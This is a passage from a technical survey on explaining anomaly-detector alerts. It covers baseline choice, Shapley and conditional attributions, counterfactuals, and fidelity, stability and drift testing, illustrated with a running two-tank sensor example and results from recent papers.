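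| Treatment of an absent sensor | Score with only sensor 1 present | Score with only sensor 2 present | Value for sensor 1 | Value for sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with its mean, 0 | 11.11 | 0 | 11.11 | 0 |
| Leave it out of the distance | 4 | 0 | 7.56 | 3.56 |

The two methods differ only in the score they compute with sensor 1 alone. Sensor 2 already reads its mean of 0, so replacing it with the mean changes nothing, and the score still includes the disagreement between the tanks. Leaving sensor 2 out removes the disagreement, and sensor 1's reading of 2 scores 2² = 4. Adding sensor 2 raises the score by the other 7.11, and averaging over the two orders splits that amount equally between the sensors.

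Both rows describe the same score exactly, and neither is obviously more faithful to the detector. They could still lead to different repairs. If sensor 2 is stuck at zero, an operator who sees "sensor 1: 100%" will send someone to inspect a working instrument. A split of 68% to 32% still ranks the wrong sensor first, but it includes the faulty one. For any detector, a method that replaces absent inputs with their mean assigns no share of the score to an input that is already at its mean, so a sensor that freezes at its mean never appears in the explanation.

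### Why the baseline matters more for anomalies

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every additive method (one whose contributions sum to a total) compares the output with a reference point, or baseline, whether or not its users chose one deliberately. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an input may seem important simply because its value differs most from the chosen baseline. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral baseline, and switching between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attribution.

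These warnings apply to any model. Anomaly scores have an additional problem because they measure how unusual a combination of readings is, and replacing some readings with baseline values creates unusual combinations. For example, the normal reading (2, 2) has a score of 4.44, but replacing sensor 2's value with 0, its most ordinary value, raises the score to 11.11. A classifier may also behave oddly on such a mixture of real and baseline values, but its output isn't meant to measure how unusual the input is. Part of the anomaly score that the method divides among the inputs may come from mixtures that the method itself created. Deletion tests, which remove inputs to check an explanation, have the same problem.

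One remedy is to fill in an absent reading with values that usually accompany the remaining ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this conditional approach can give input 2 a non-zero Shapley value even if the model uses only input 1, because the two inputs are correlated. The value then reflects the information an input carries, whether or not the model uses it. Filling in values independently of the others avoids this but can produce impossible combinations.

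Data is also scarce for alerts. To estimate which values usually accompany the flagged readings, a program needs normal examples that resemble them, but the detector flagged those readings because such examples are rare. Takeishi and Kawahara call it unrealistic to approximate the conditional distribution when an anomaly is present.

Another remedy is to choose a better baseline. *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (2020) uses the point nearest to the anomaly among those the detector scores as clearly normal. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* follows the same principle, on the grounds that people understand an event better by contrast with a familiar example, and that the nearest example gives the simplest contrast. It also picks candidate baselines from each of the system's modes, such as heating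 and cooling, so that they don't all come from the most common mode.

Even so, several baselines may be reasonable. The table below compares three for the two tanks, and all three score below the alert threshold. Shapley values and integrated gradients give identical results for each baseline because the score is quadratic.

| Baseline | Distance from (2, 0) | Score at the baseline | Value for sensor 1 | Value for sensor 2 |
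|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 11.11 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.11 | 6.11 | 3.89 |
| (2, 2) | 2.00 | 4.44 | 0 | 6.67 |

The baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally far from the flagged reading, but each attributes the whole score to a different sensor. The explanation from (0, 0) is that the tanks are at their average level and sensor 1 reads too high, while the explanation from (2, 2) is that both tanks are fuller than usual and sensor 2 reads too low. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* describes a similar case, in which equally distant baselines lie in different modes, and accepts the conflicting attributions as valid. The paper proves only that two baselines very close to each other give nearly the same attribution.

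*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) averages over many baselines, which removes the need to pick one. However, averaging can mix two explanations when only one is right. The average of the results for baselines (0, 0) and (2, 2) is 5.56 for sensor 1 and 3.33 for sensor 2, which fits neither a jump in sensor 1 nor a stuck sensor 2.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give an example with five strongly correlated variables. Each has a mean of 0, and the readings are 0, 1, 2, 2.2 and 2.5. Variables 3, 4 and 5 get the largest contributions when the readings are compared with the mean, because they are furthest from 0. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser then compute a different reference point by estimating each value from the readings that look sound, which gives values between 2.0 and 2.3. Variable 1 gets by far the largest contribution against this reference, and the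 algorithm flags variables 1 and 2. The choice of reference therefore determines whether variables 3, 4 and 5 appear too high or variables 1 and 2 appear too low. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser say the mean is suited to explaining how an observation differs from the whole dataset, and the estimated reference to finding individual readings that do not fit the rest. An operator looking for a broken sensor probably wants the estimated reference.

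### Letting the flagged data determine the baseline

Takeishi and Kawahara designed a characteristic function specifically for anomaly scores. They hold the present inputs at their flagged values and search for replacements for the absent ones that make the score as low as possible:

- v(S) = lowest score reachable near the flagged data by changing only the inputs outside S

The remaining score is then due to the present inputs alone, since no nearby values of the absent inputs can lower it further. This avoids the artificial disagreement that a fixed baseline can create. For the two tanks, holding sensor 1 at 2 gives a lowest score of 4, with sensor 2 at 1.6. Holding sensor 2 at 0 gives a lowest score of 0, with sensor 1 also at 0. If the search can range far enough, the Shapley values are therefore 7.56 and 3.56, the same as when the absent sensor is left out. Unlike leaving a sensor out,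 the search also works for detectors that cannot run with an input missing.

Searching separately for every group of inputs would take far too long, so Takeishi and Kawahara use an approximation:

1. Run one search with every input free to change, then one for each input with only that input held fixed. With 51 inputs, this makes 52 searches.
2. Draw a random sample of groups. For each group, fill in the absent inputs with the average of the relevant search results.
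3. Run the detector on each filled-in example and fit the Shapley values to the scores by least squares.

The searches require gradients. Takeishi and Kawahara report that the method is quick for 100 to 500 inputs, but that handling more is still an open problem. A window of 50 readings from each of 51 sensors has 2,550 inputs, so a designer may have to treat each sensor's whole history as one input.

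The approximation can change the result. For the two tanks, averaging fills in sensor 2 with 0.8, halfway between 0 and 1.6, and the values become 8.44 and 2.67. Their formula also includes a small penalty to keep the replacements close to the flagged data. As written, it divides by the square of the current reading, so an implementation would need to handle sensors that read exactly zero. Some detectors also give low scores to readings that no real plant would produce, and a search for low scores may well find those readings.

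Takeishi and Kawahara tested the method on six public datasets, including medical records and network intrusions. They disturbed one randomly chosen input in a normal record, then checked how high each method ranked it. They did this 100 times for each dataset and measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the disturbed input always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Kernel SHAP's results depended heavily on the baseline. One version used eight typical training records as baselines, and another used the eight nearest to the flagged record. With an autoencoder as the detector, switching to the nearest records raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.30 to 0.85 on the intrusion data and from 0.57 to 0.96 on a chemical dataset.

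Takeishi and Kawahara's method was best or joint best in 12 of 24 combinations of dataset and detector. But for the autoencoder that used reconstruction error as its score, ranking the inputs by that error beat their method on three of the six datasets and matched it on a fourth. They suggest that the ranking did well because they disturbed inputs independently of the rest of the data. The ranking might do worse in a plant, where faults spread from one sensor to the next. It is still a sensible first method to try, because the detector already computes the errors.

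Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, take replacement values from real normal data instead of searching for them. For each sensor, their method works as follows:

1. Set aside the sensor's readings and use the other sensors' readings in the flagged window as the context.
2. Find the K normal windows whose context is most similar. Mishra and colleagues use K = 3.
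3. Replace the sensor's readings with those from each of the three windows in turn, keep everything else, and rerun the detector.
4. Take the average fall in the score as the sensor's contribution.

As a formula, with W for the flagged window and W′ for a similar normal one,

- contribution of sensor j = average over the K windows of [score(W) − score(W with sensor j's readings from W′)]

The method works with any detector, differentiable or not, but the designer has to store normal data. For 51 sensors, it takes 153 extra runs of the detector. To make step 2 faster and less sensitive to noise, Mishra and colleagues compare short summaries of the windows. In one version, a neural network compresses each window to eight numbers. A network trained on complete windows needs a substitute value for the sensor that step 1 sets aside, so a small baseline problem remains.

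The two-tank example assumes normally distributed data and enough of it to find close matches. When sensor 1 reads 2, sensor 2 normally reads about 1.6, and replacing sensor 2's reading with such values lowers the score by 6.11 on average. When sensor 2 reads 0, sensor 1 normally also reads about 0, and replacing sensor 1's reading with such values lowers the score by 10.11 on average. Both sensors are therefore strong candidates for the cause of the high score. If the replacements were instead drawn at random from normal data, regardless of the other sensor's reading, the average reductions would be 8.33 for sensor 1 and −2.78 for sensor 2. The negative value means that a random normal reading from sensor 2 raises the score on average, because it is seldom consistent with a reading of 2 from sensor 1.

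These contributions don't add up to the score (10.11 and 6.11 make 16.22), so a display should not show them as shares of it. A sensor that the detector doesn't use gets exactly zero, because replacing its readings cannot change the score. The conditional approach to Shapley values lacks this guarantee. Mishra and colleagues also show that conditional and random replacement must give similar results when a sensor's normal readings depend little on the others, so the extra work of conditional replacement is worthwhile mainly in tightly connected systems.

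The shortage of comparable normal data remains a problem. A search for the three nearest windows always returns three windows, however little they resemble the flagged one. If a fault has already spread to most sensors, the context is abnormal too, and the replacements may come from an unrelated operating state. The method also replaces one sensor at a time, so if two sensors fail together, replacing one may barely lower the score because the other is still abnormal. The method is probably most reliable early in an anomaly, while most of the plant is still behaving normally. An interface could show the distance to the nearest windows as a warning, though operators would need some help interpreting it.

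### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change to the data that would have prevented the alert. In the version that Srinivasan, Singapura Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, start from, a program begins with the flagged data x and adjusts a copy x′ step by step to minimise

- score(x′) + λ × distance(x, x′)

The distance term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. The method needs a differentiable detector and can take a lot of computation, since every step requires a gradient. Srinivasan and colleagues ran 75,000 steps.

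With a threshold of 7.38, the smallest change that would have stopped the tank alert, by straight-line distance, moves sensor 1 from 2 to 1.77 and sensor 2 from 0 to 0.18. Because it changes both readings a little, it doesn't help find a faulty sensor. Changing only one reading would also work, but sensor 1 would have to fall to 1.63 or sensor 2 rise to 0.50. None of these numbers is what a sensor should have read. If sensor 2 is stuck, its correct reading is probably around 1.6, but a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

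Srinivasan and colleagues ran into the same spreading with real data, so they let the search change only the signals whose reconstruction error stays high for more than 90% of the window. They also set λ to zero, so the objective no longer keeps the change small. They tested the method on a truck and on a laboratory rig that circulates water.

| Data | Search | Signals changed | Results the detector accepts as normal |
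|---|---|---|---|
| Water rig, 8 signals | All signals | 100% | 72% |
| Water rig, 8 signals | Selected signals | 16% | 67% |
| Truck, 11 signals | All signals | 99% | 93% |
| Truck, 11 signals | Selected signals | 17% | 99% |

A counterfactual that changes one or two signals is much easier to read than one that changes all of them. But because the method selects signals by reconstruction error, it can pick a healthy signal that merely correlates with a faulty one. On the water rig, it found no working counterfactual for a third of the alerts. It succeeded for 68% of real anomalies and 68% of false alarms, so finding a counterfactual is not evidence that an alert is real.

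One of their truck examples resembles the two tanks. Signals 7 and 8 normally have a correlation of 0.99, but signal 7 had gone flat. The counterfactual replaced the flat line with a curve that followed signal 8, and for anomalies of this type it restored the correlation to 0.93. Srinivasan and colleagues used their knowledge of the truck to conclude that the sensor for signal 7 was broken. A single pair of readings could not have shown this, but a flat line next to a moving one over a whole window is good evidence of a stuck sensor. A chart of both signals might have been enough to show the fault.

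A counterfactual for a time series also has to be something the system could plausibly do. *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on predicting machine failures, notes that treating a series as an unordered list of numbers often produces implausible or discontinuous counterfactuals, such as a tank level that drops for one second and then returns. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative network, to produce a complete repaired version of the data that shows what it should have looked like. *PUPAE* (2024) searches for the smallest change that would make the anomaly resemble a particular stretch of the training data. An engineer can then look up that stretch and judge whether it is a fair comparison.

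Several different changes to the inputs would usually clear an alert, so *Diverse Counterfactual Explanations for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2022) generates a set of them. For the two tanks, "sensor 1 lower, or sensor 2 higher" would be less misleading than either half alone. The set also shows engineers where the detector separates normal from anomalous readings. An operator with two minutes would probably want no more than two alternatives, each with a way to check it.

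### When the detector makes attribution unnecessary

A rule-based detector needs none of these methods. If a rule raises an alert when a tank's level exceeds 90% while its inlet valve is open, the explanation is the rule and the current readings: "Level 93%, limit 90%, inlet valve open." This explanation is exact and requires no extra computation. An attribution that assigned 70% of the alert to the level and 30% to the valve would be harder to understand and less accurate, because the rule requires both conditions.

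Detectors built on physical equations have a similar advantage. Suppose water enters a tank at 2 cubic metres a minute and leaves at 1, and the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres. The level should rise by 10 centimetres a minute. If it does not move, the detector can report the mismatch and list the four possible explanations: a wrong inflow reading, a wrong outflow reading, a stuck level sensor or a leak. A second equation can shorten the list. If the inflow reading matches the reading from the meter on the pump that feeds the tank, the inflow reading is probably right. Takeishi and Kawahara say that, in principle, an anomaly can be rigorously localised only with a physical or causal model of the system, and they present attribution as a substitute when no such model exists.

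Some learned detectors also have explanations built in. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes a detector that scores data along many directions, each a weighted combination of inputs. The directions in which the data stand out show which combination is abnormal, and the detector can mark each input as too high or too low without extra computation. However, it measures each input against its median, so a sensor stuck at its median would get no share of the score. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) presents an image detector that counts objects and reports the observed and normal numbers, so an alert such as "three screws, normally four" needs no further attribution.

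If the sensors are statistically independent, a simpler calculation may be enough. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (2025) shows that, in this case, testing a sensor's Shapley value against a threshold gives the same decisions as testing a single term in the Shapley formula, the score for that sensor alone. The many other terms add computation without improving the decision.

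Attribution becomes useful again when a system adds up hundreds of weighted rules into one risk score, because nobody can read them all in two minutes.

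## Testing whether an explanation matches the detector

Two attributions can add up to the same anomaly score and still point to different sensors, as happened with the two tanks. Fidelity tests help a designer choose between them. The tester alters the flagged data or the detector itself, then checks whether the score or the explanation changes as it should. These tests don't require knowing what went wrong in the plant, so an explanation of a false alarm can still have perfect fidelity.

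A reasonable procedure is to take a few hundred recent alerts and, for each one:

1. Remove the inputs that the explanation names and record how far the score falls.
2. Keep only those inputs and record how far the score falls.
3. Repeat both steps with the same number of randomly chosen inputs.
4. Change the flagged data very slightly and compare the new explanation with the old one.
5. Replace the detector's weights with random numbers and compare the explanations again.

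Only step 5 requires access to the inside of the detector.

### Removing and keeping inputs

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the usual measures for steps 1 and 2. They worked with programs that classify text, but the formulas carry over if the anomaly score replaces the classifier's probability:

- comprehensiveness = score(all inputs) − score(all inputs except the named ones)
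- sufficiency = score(all inputs) − score(named inputs only)

Comprehensiveness should be high, but sufficiency should be low despite its name, because it measures how much the score falls when the tester keeps only the inputs cited in the explanation. Negative comprehensiveness means that the score rose when the tester removed the inputs that supposedly caused it.

Suppose five sensors contribute 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to a score of 10, and the explanation names the top two. Removing those two lowers the score by 7, and keeping only those two lowers it by 3. For two randomly chosen sensors, the average reductions would be 4 and 6. The explanation is clearly better than chance, and no other pair of sensors would do as well. When the score is a simple sum like this, the two reductions always add up to the whole score, so measuring one of them is enough.

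Both results also depend on how many inputs the explanation names. Naming all five sensors would give perfect scores, a drop of 10 and a loss of 0, but the explanation would be useless to an operator with two minutes. To account for this, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several explanation lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

Another measure is the share of inputs the tester has to remove, in order of rank, before the decision changes. With an alert threshold of 5, removing the top sensor in the example leaves a score of 6 and removing the top two leaves 3, so the tester has to remove two of the five sensors to cancel the alert. This measure is closer to what an operator cares about. However, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that do best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency.

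### When inputs interact

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results when the score is not a sum. Suppose the score is the larger of two readings, both 8, and a reading is removed by setting it to 0. An explanation that names only one reading has perfect sufficiency, because that reading alone keeps the score at 8. But its comprehensiveness is zero, since the other reading keeps the score at 8 when the named one is removed.

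If the score is instead the smaller of the two readings, removing either reading brings it to 0, but so does keeping only one.

| Score | Readings named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two readings, both 8 | One | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of two readings, both 8 | Both | 8 | 0 |
| Smaller of two readings, both 8 | One | 8 | 8 |
| Smaller of two readings, both 8 | Both | 8 | 0 |

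A tester who measured only sufficiency would approve the one-reading explanation for the larger-reading score, but an operator who then repaired the named sensor would find the alert still active. Measuring only comprehensiveness would miss that a one-reading explanation is incomplete for the smaller-reading score, where the alert needs both readings. So it's worth reporting both measures, and testing groups of inputs as well as single ones when the plant has duplicate sensors.

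### Why a random ranking is needed

A comprehensiveness of 0.2 might be a good result for one detector but not for another, because some detectors lose much of their score whatever the tester removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also measured the comprehensiveness of ten random rankings and averaged the results. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to check against documents, LIME's top-ranked words had a comprehensiveness of 0.212, compared with 0.034 for random words. Ranking the words by attention, a set of weights that the network computes internally, gave 0.037, hardly better than random.

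Attention looked much better when DeYoung and colleagues compared it with evidence marked by people. On reports of medical trials, it scored 0.506 for agreement with that evidence, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scored 0.014. Yet its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as random. The classifier was poor at this task, which weakens the comparison, but the result still illustrates that an explanation can be plausible and have no measurable fidelity.

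An explanation can also describe a classifier correctly and still fail a test of explanation quality. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, trained a simple linear classifier to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that the top-left pixel contributed most to every class. The change raised every class's score equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The exact explanation now pointed to an empty corner instead of the digit, and its result on a popular test of whether explanations point to the object in the picture fell from 100% to 0%.

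Dhanuka and Rastogi (2025), in *PROVEX*, report some of the best fidelity figures for alerts, but they don't compare them with figures for a random ranking. They added explanations to KAIROS, an intrusion detector that represents a computer's activity as a graph, with programs and files as nodes and events, such as a program reading a file, as edges. KAIROS tries to predict the type of each event, and the worse its prediction, the more anomalous it considers the event. They report a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15 for GNNExplainer, one of three explanation methods they tried.

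These numbers are good at face value. However, they come from one recorded attack on one computer, and without a random ranking for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the drop any set of edges would have caused. The paper also describes sufficiency in two opposite ways. Its methods section treats a high value as good, while its evaluation defines sufficiency as a loss and treats a low value as good. A result of 0.15 would be weak in the first case and strong in the second, and the evaluation's formula supports the second.

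More convincing evidence comes from a small experiment. Dhanuka and Rastogi removed single edges that came from GraphMask, another of the three methods, and reran the detector.

| Removed event | Importance according to GraphMask | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a command shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell accesses a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
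| Shell contacts an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Remote-login service accesses a log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Task scheduler accesses a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

The two low-ranked events are a rough control, though two is very few. The three large drops add up to 171%, which would be impossible if each event contributed separately to the score. The detector seems to respond to the events in combination, somewhat like the score that needs both readings. Showing the importance values as shares of the alert would therefore be misleading, even though the ranking looks right.

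### Removing inputs creates unnatural data

Removing a reading means replacing it with another value, so the detector may score data the plant would never produce. Wang and Wang show how much this can distort results for image classifiers. They masked pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions behind a classification, and compared this with masking pixels at random. At first, random masking lowered the classifier's score faster, which, taken at face value, would mean that a random ranking is the better explanation.

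The pattern of the masking appears to explain much of this. The pixels that Grad-CAM highlights form a solid patch, while random masking scatters dots over the whole picture, which seems to disturb the network more. When Wang and Wang masked random pixels within the Grad-CAM region, the score fell faster than with either method alone, so both the importance of the pixels and the damage to the picture contributed to the drop.

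With an anomaly detector, a replacement value can itself raise the score, as it did earlier for the two connected tanks. Suppose both tanks are unusually full, with sensor readings of (3, 3). These readings score 10, above the alert threshold of 7.38. Replacing sensor 1 with its mean of 0 makes the sensors disagree, which raises the score to 25. An explanation that names sensor 1 then has a comprehensiveness of −15. Its sufficiency is also −15, because keeping only sensor 1 means replacing sensor 2, which creates the same disagreement. The comprehensiveness would normally indicate a very poor explanation and the sufficiency a better than perfect one, but both values result from the disagreement created by the replacement, so neither shows whether the explanation matches the detector.

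A more natural replacement for sensor 1 is 2.4, its usual level when sensor 2 reads 3. This lowers the score only from 10 to 9, which makes sense because both tanks are too full and correcting one sensor would not clear the alert.

The choice of replacement can also favour a particular method. When the tanks read (2, 0), Shapley values with a baseline of (0, 0) assign the whole score of 11.11 to sensor 1. If the tester replaces removed readings with 0, this explanation gets a perfect result, with a drop of 11.11 and a loss of 0, but only because the test uses the same baseline as the explanation. Replacing sensor 2's reading with 1.6, its usual value when sensor 1 reads 2, would lower the score by 7.11, so sensor 2 matters too.

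Wang and Wang conclude that no replacement value is neutral. Testers can therefore use at least two kinds of replacement, such as the mean and values from similar normal data, and rely only on conclusions that hold for all of them. Replacing the randomly chosen inputs should also disrupt the data about as much as replacing the inputs listed in the explanation. If the explanation tends to list neighbouring sensors on one machine, testers could compare it with random groups of neighbouring sensors.

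Some researchers retrain the model on data with the inputs already removed, so that the gaps in the test data also appear in the training data. This requires a new model for each number of inputs removed, and the results apply to those new models instead of the detector that raised the alert.

A method can also fail a removal test because it measures something other than contribution. Suppose a linear score gives a weight of 5 to a reading of 0.1 and a weight of 1 to a reading of 3. The gradient correctly ranks the 0.1 reading first, because a small change to it has five times the effect. But removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, while removing the other reading lowers it by 3. Wang and Wang argue that removal tests suit only methods meant to measure contributions, and that the tests are sound only when those contributions are additive.

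### Small changes and random weights

An explanation that changes with every flicker of a sensor is hard to act on. The usual measure of stability compares the ranking of the inputs before and after a small change to the data:

- stability = average Spearman correlation between ranking(x) and ranking(x + small change)

The Spearman correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For n inputs it equals 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the number of places each input moves between the two rankings. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.9, whether the swap is at the top or the bottom. A tester should therefore also check how often the top input changes, since the operator may read only that one.

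A test of whether an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly should use changes no larger than the sensors' normal measurement noise. Even then, an unstable explanation may be accurate. For example, if the detector's score is the larger of two readings, 8.1 and 8.0, a change of 0.2 can switch which reading determines the score, and a faithful explanation would switch too.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim to prove a general version of this conflict. They argue that when inputs are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of others, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and choosing between two such inputs amounts to a coin flip. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, who checked the theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. That check doesn't establish how well their definitions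 fit real sensors. For two thermometers in the same pipe, though, the practical advice to show them as one input is sensible enough.

High stability is not evidence of fidelity, because a display that always showed the same ranking would be perfectly stable. Step 5 detects this kind of failure:

- dependence on the explainer = Spearman correlation between ranking(trained detector) and ranking(same detector with random weights)

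The detector's weights hold what it learned in training, so a ranking that stays much the same when they are replaced cannot depend much on that learning. A chart that ranks sensors by their distance from their usual values doesn't use the weights, so its rankings before and after the replacement would have a correlation of 1. Operators might find that chart useful, but it does not explain this detector. A low correlation proves little by itself, since random rankings would also produce one.

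### The costliest method scored below random

Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026) applied nearly all of these tests to one detector, StrGNN, in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*. StrGNN looks for unusual connections in a network that changes over time. They ran it on 59,835 messages between 1,899 users, with artificial anomalies added. For each connection, StrGNN examines the surrounding connections in five successive snapshots, so an explanation has to identify which connections and which snapshot were important.

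Nekka and colleagues divide each change in the detector's probability by the largest change it can show, which they measure by hiding all the evidence. This makes detectors easier to compare. For snapshots they define

- temporal fidelity = drop after removing the named snapshot / drop after removing a random snapshot

A random choice should score about 1, and it scored 0.973. The other methods were a gradient multiplied by the input, a search run separately for each alert to find the important evidence behind it, and a neural network that learns to explain all alerts. The network was trained in two ways, a basic one and a full one that also rewards it for finding the important snapshot.

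| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Temporal fidelity | Stability | Milliseconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.228 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.336 | 0.656 | 1.842 | 0.405 | 1.8 |
| Separate search per alert | 0.337 | 0.556 | 0.836 | 0.538 | 178 |
| Explainer network, basic training | 0.221 | 0.800 | 1.081 | 0.863 | 0.6 |
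| Explainer network, full training | 0.317 | 0.739 | 1.601 | 0.913 | 0.7 |

The separate search took about 270 times as long as the fully trained network and had the best sufficiency, but the snapshots it selected mattered less to the detector than randomly chosen ones. Nekka and colleagues attribute this to the search treating all five snapshots as a single pool of evidence. The search would help an analyst find the suspicious connections fairly well, but it would be less reliable than guessing for finding when the trouble began.

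Fidelity needs to be tested separately from stability. The network with basic training had a stability of 0.863, but its comprehensiveness was no better than random.

Nekka and colleagues recommend their fully trained network for explaining long lists of alerts. Its stability and speed support this choice better than its fidelity does. The simple gradient did better on all three fidelity measures and took under two milliseconds. The network's results also varied a lot across three training runs. Its average lead over the random ranking was less than two standard deviations on each fidelity measure, which counts as a tie under the rule Nekka and colleagues apply to their own comparisons.

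When Nekka and colleagues replaced the detector's weights with random ones, the explainer network's new rankings still had a correlation of 0.272 with the old ones. They say some correlation is expected because the explainer keeps its own trained weights. That is reasonable, but it also means that part of the ranking comes from the explainer and not from the detector. Retraining the explainer on the randomised detector would allow a fairer comparison with methods that have no weights of their own.

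Before running any tests, they also found five errors in the detector's published code. One scrambled the order of the time steps, so the detector's third step, for example, did not correspond to the third snapshot. This error would have made any explanation of when an anomaly occurred meaningless.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An attribution can pass the removal tests and still mislead an operator who wants to know what a small correction would do. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the score and its baseline value. It is linear if, when a score is the sum of two simpler scores, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions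 to those two.

According to the theorem, any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing about how a model behaves, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Suppose an operator uses the contributions to decide whether the score would rise or fall if a reading changed. In the worst case,

- share of rises correctly identified + share of falls correctly identified ≤ 1

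which is no better than flipping a coin.

For example, a detector with one sensor might give a score of 0 at the baseline reading of 0 and a score of 8 at the flagged reading of 2. Completeness requires the sensor's contribution to be 8, whether the score is still rising at 2 or peaked at 1.5 and is falling. Lowering the reading slightly would reduce the score in the first case and increase it in the second. Comprehensiveness is also 8 in both cases, so a removal test would not reveal the difference.

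The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they usually do. It doesn't apply if the score is known to be linear, since the slope is then the same everywhere. Gradients are still informative about very small changes. The theorem also doesn't cover methods such as LIME, whose weights need not add up to the score, though these methods may also fail.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it directly. A detector that scores a thousand windows a second could finish 20,000 runs in 20 seconds, and many questions about alerts need far fewer. For example, the system can lower a pressure reading by 5% and run the detector once to see whether the alert would clear.

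### Drift and when to repeat the tests

A detector's data change over time, so good fidelity at launch may not last. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, studied this with a public dataset of card transactions. The detector was an isolation forest, which scores a transaction by how few random splits separate it from the rest. Ozechi trained it on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four successive windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, 54% to 70% of the 376 inputs had a significantly different distribution than in training. Ozechi also tested for changes in how the inputs related to fraud and found none.

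The explanations came from ExIFFI, a method that reads importance from the forest's splits. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked inputs with their median values from training:

- fidelity = |new score − old score| / old score

Four more forests, each trained on one of the later windows, went through the same test.

| Training data | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change from window 1 to 4 |
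|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest 60% | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

The last row casts doubt on Ozechi's interpretation of the decline as a loss of fidelity under drift. A forest trained on window 4 should suit that window best, but its fidelity was lowest there and highest in window 1, as it was for every other forest. Perhaps the later transactions are harder to explain with five inputs. The declines are also small, and the paper gives no error ranges for them.

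The measure has two weaknesses. First, it ignores the direction of the change, so a replacement that made a transaction look more abnormal would count as fidelity. For the two full tanks, where replacing one reading raised the score from 10 to 25, it would give 150%. Second, an explanation can be far better than random and still account for little of the score. Replacing ExIFFI's top input had 23.8 times the effect of replacing a random one, but replacing all five top inputs changed the score by only about 3%.

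Updating the detector had a larger effect. Ozechi also retrained the forest on all the data up to each window and tested the original forest's explanations on these newer versions. The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the fidelity of newly generated ones. The gap was already 25% in window 1 and did not grow steadily afterwards, which suggests that replacing the model mattered more than time. Ozechi recommends regenerating explanations after every model update when people need an accurate account of current decisions.

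Designers should probably repeat the fidelity tests at each update, before operators see explanations from the new version. Between updates, a test on recent alerts makes sense whenever the inputs shift noticeably. One study of one dataset cannot justify a fixed testing interval. Checking only that the rankings stay similar would not be enough, because the original forest's rankings correlated at 0.81 to 0.83 from one window to the next while its measured fidelity fell.

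If a plant keeps explanations with its records of past faults, it should label each one with the version of the detector that produced it. Before comparing an old case with a new alert, an engineer can then rerun the old explanation on the current version.

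## Testing whether an explanation finds the real cause

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still send the operator to the wrong component. Suppose an attacker falsifies a water tank's level reading so that the tank appears nearly empty. The controller opens the inlet valve, the flow rises, and a minute or two later the anomaly score crosses its threshold. By then the flow reading may be further from its expected value than the level reading. An attribution that ranks the flow meter first is faithful if its reading contributes most to the score. But the flow meter is working properly, and the tank keeps filling while the operator inspects the meter.

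Measuring this kind of error requires faults with a known cause. A tester can manipulate a component in a real plant or a simulator, alter the readings in an existing recording, or ask an expert to label the causes of past faults. The tester then runs the detector and the explanation method as usual and checks where the component at fault appears in the ranking.

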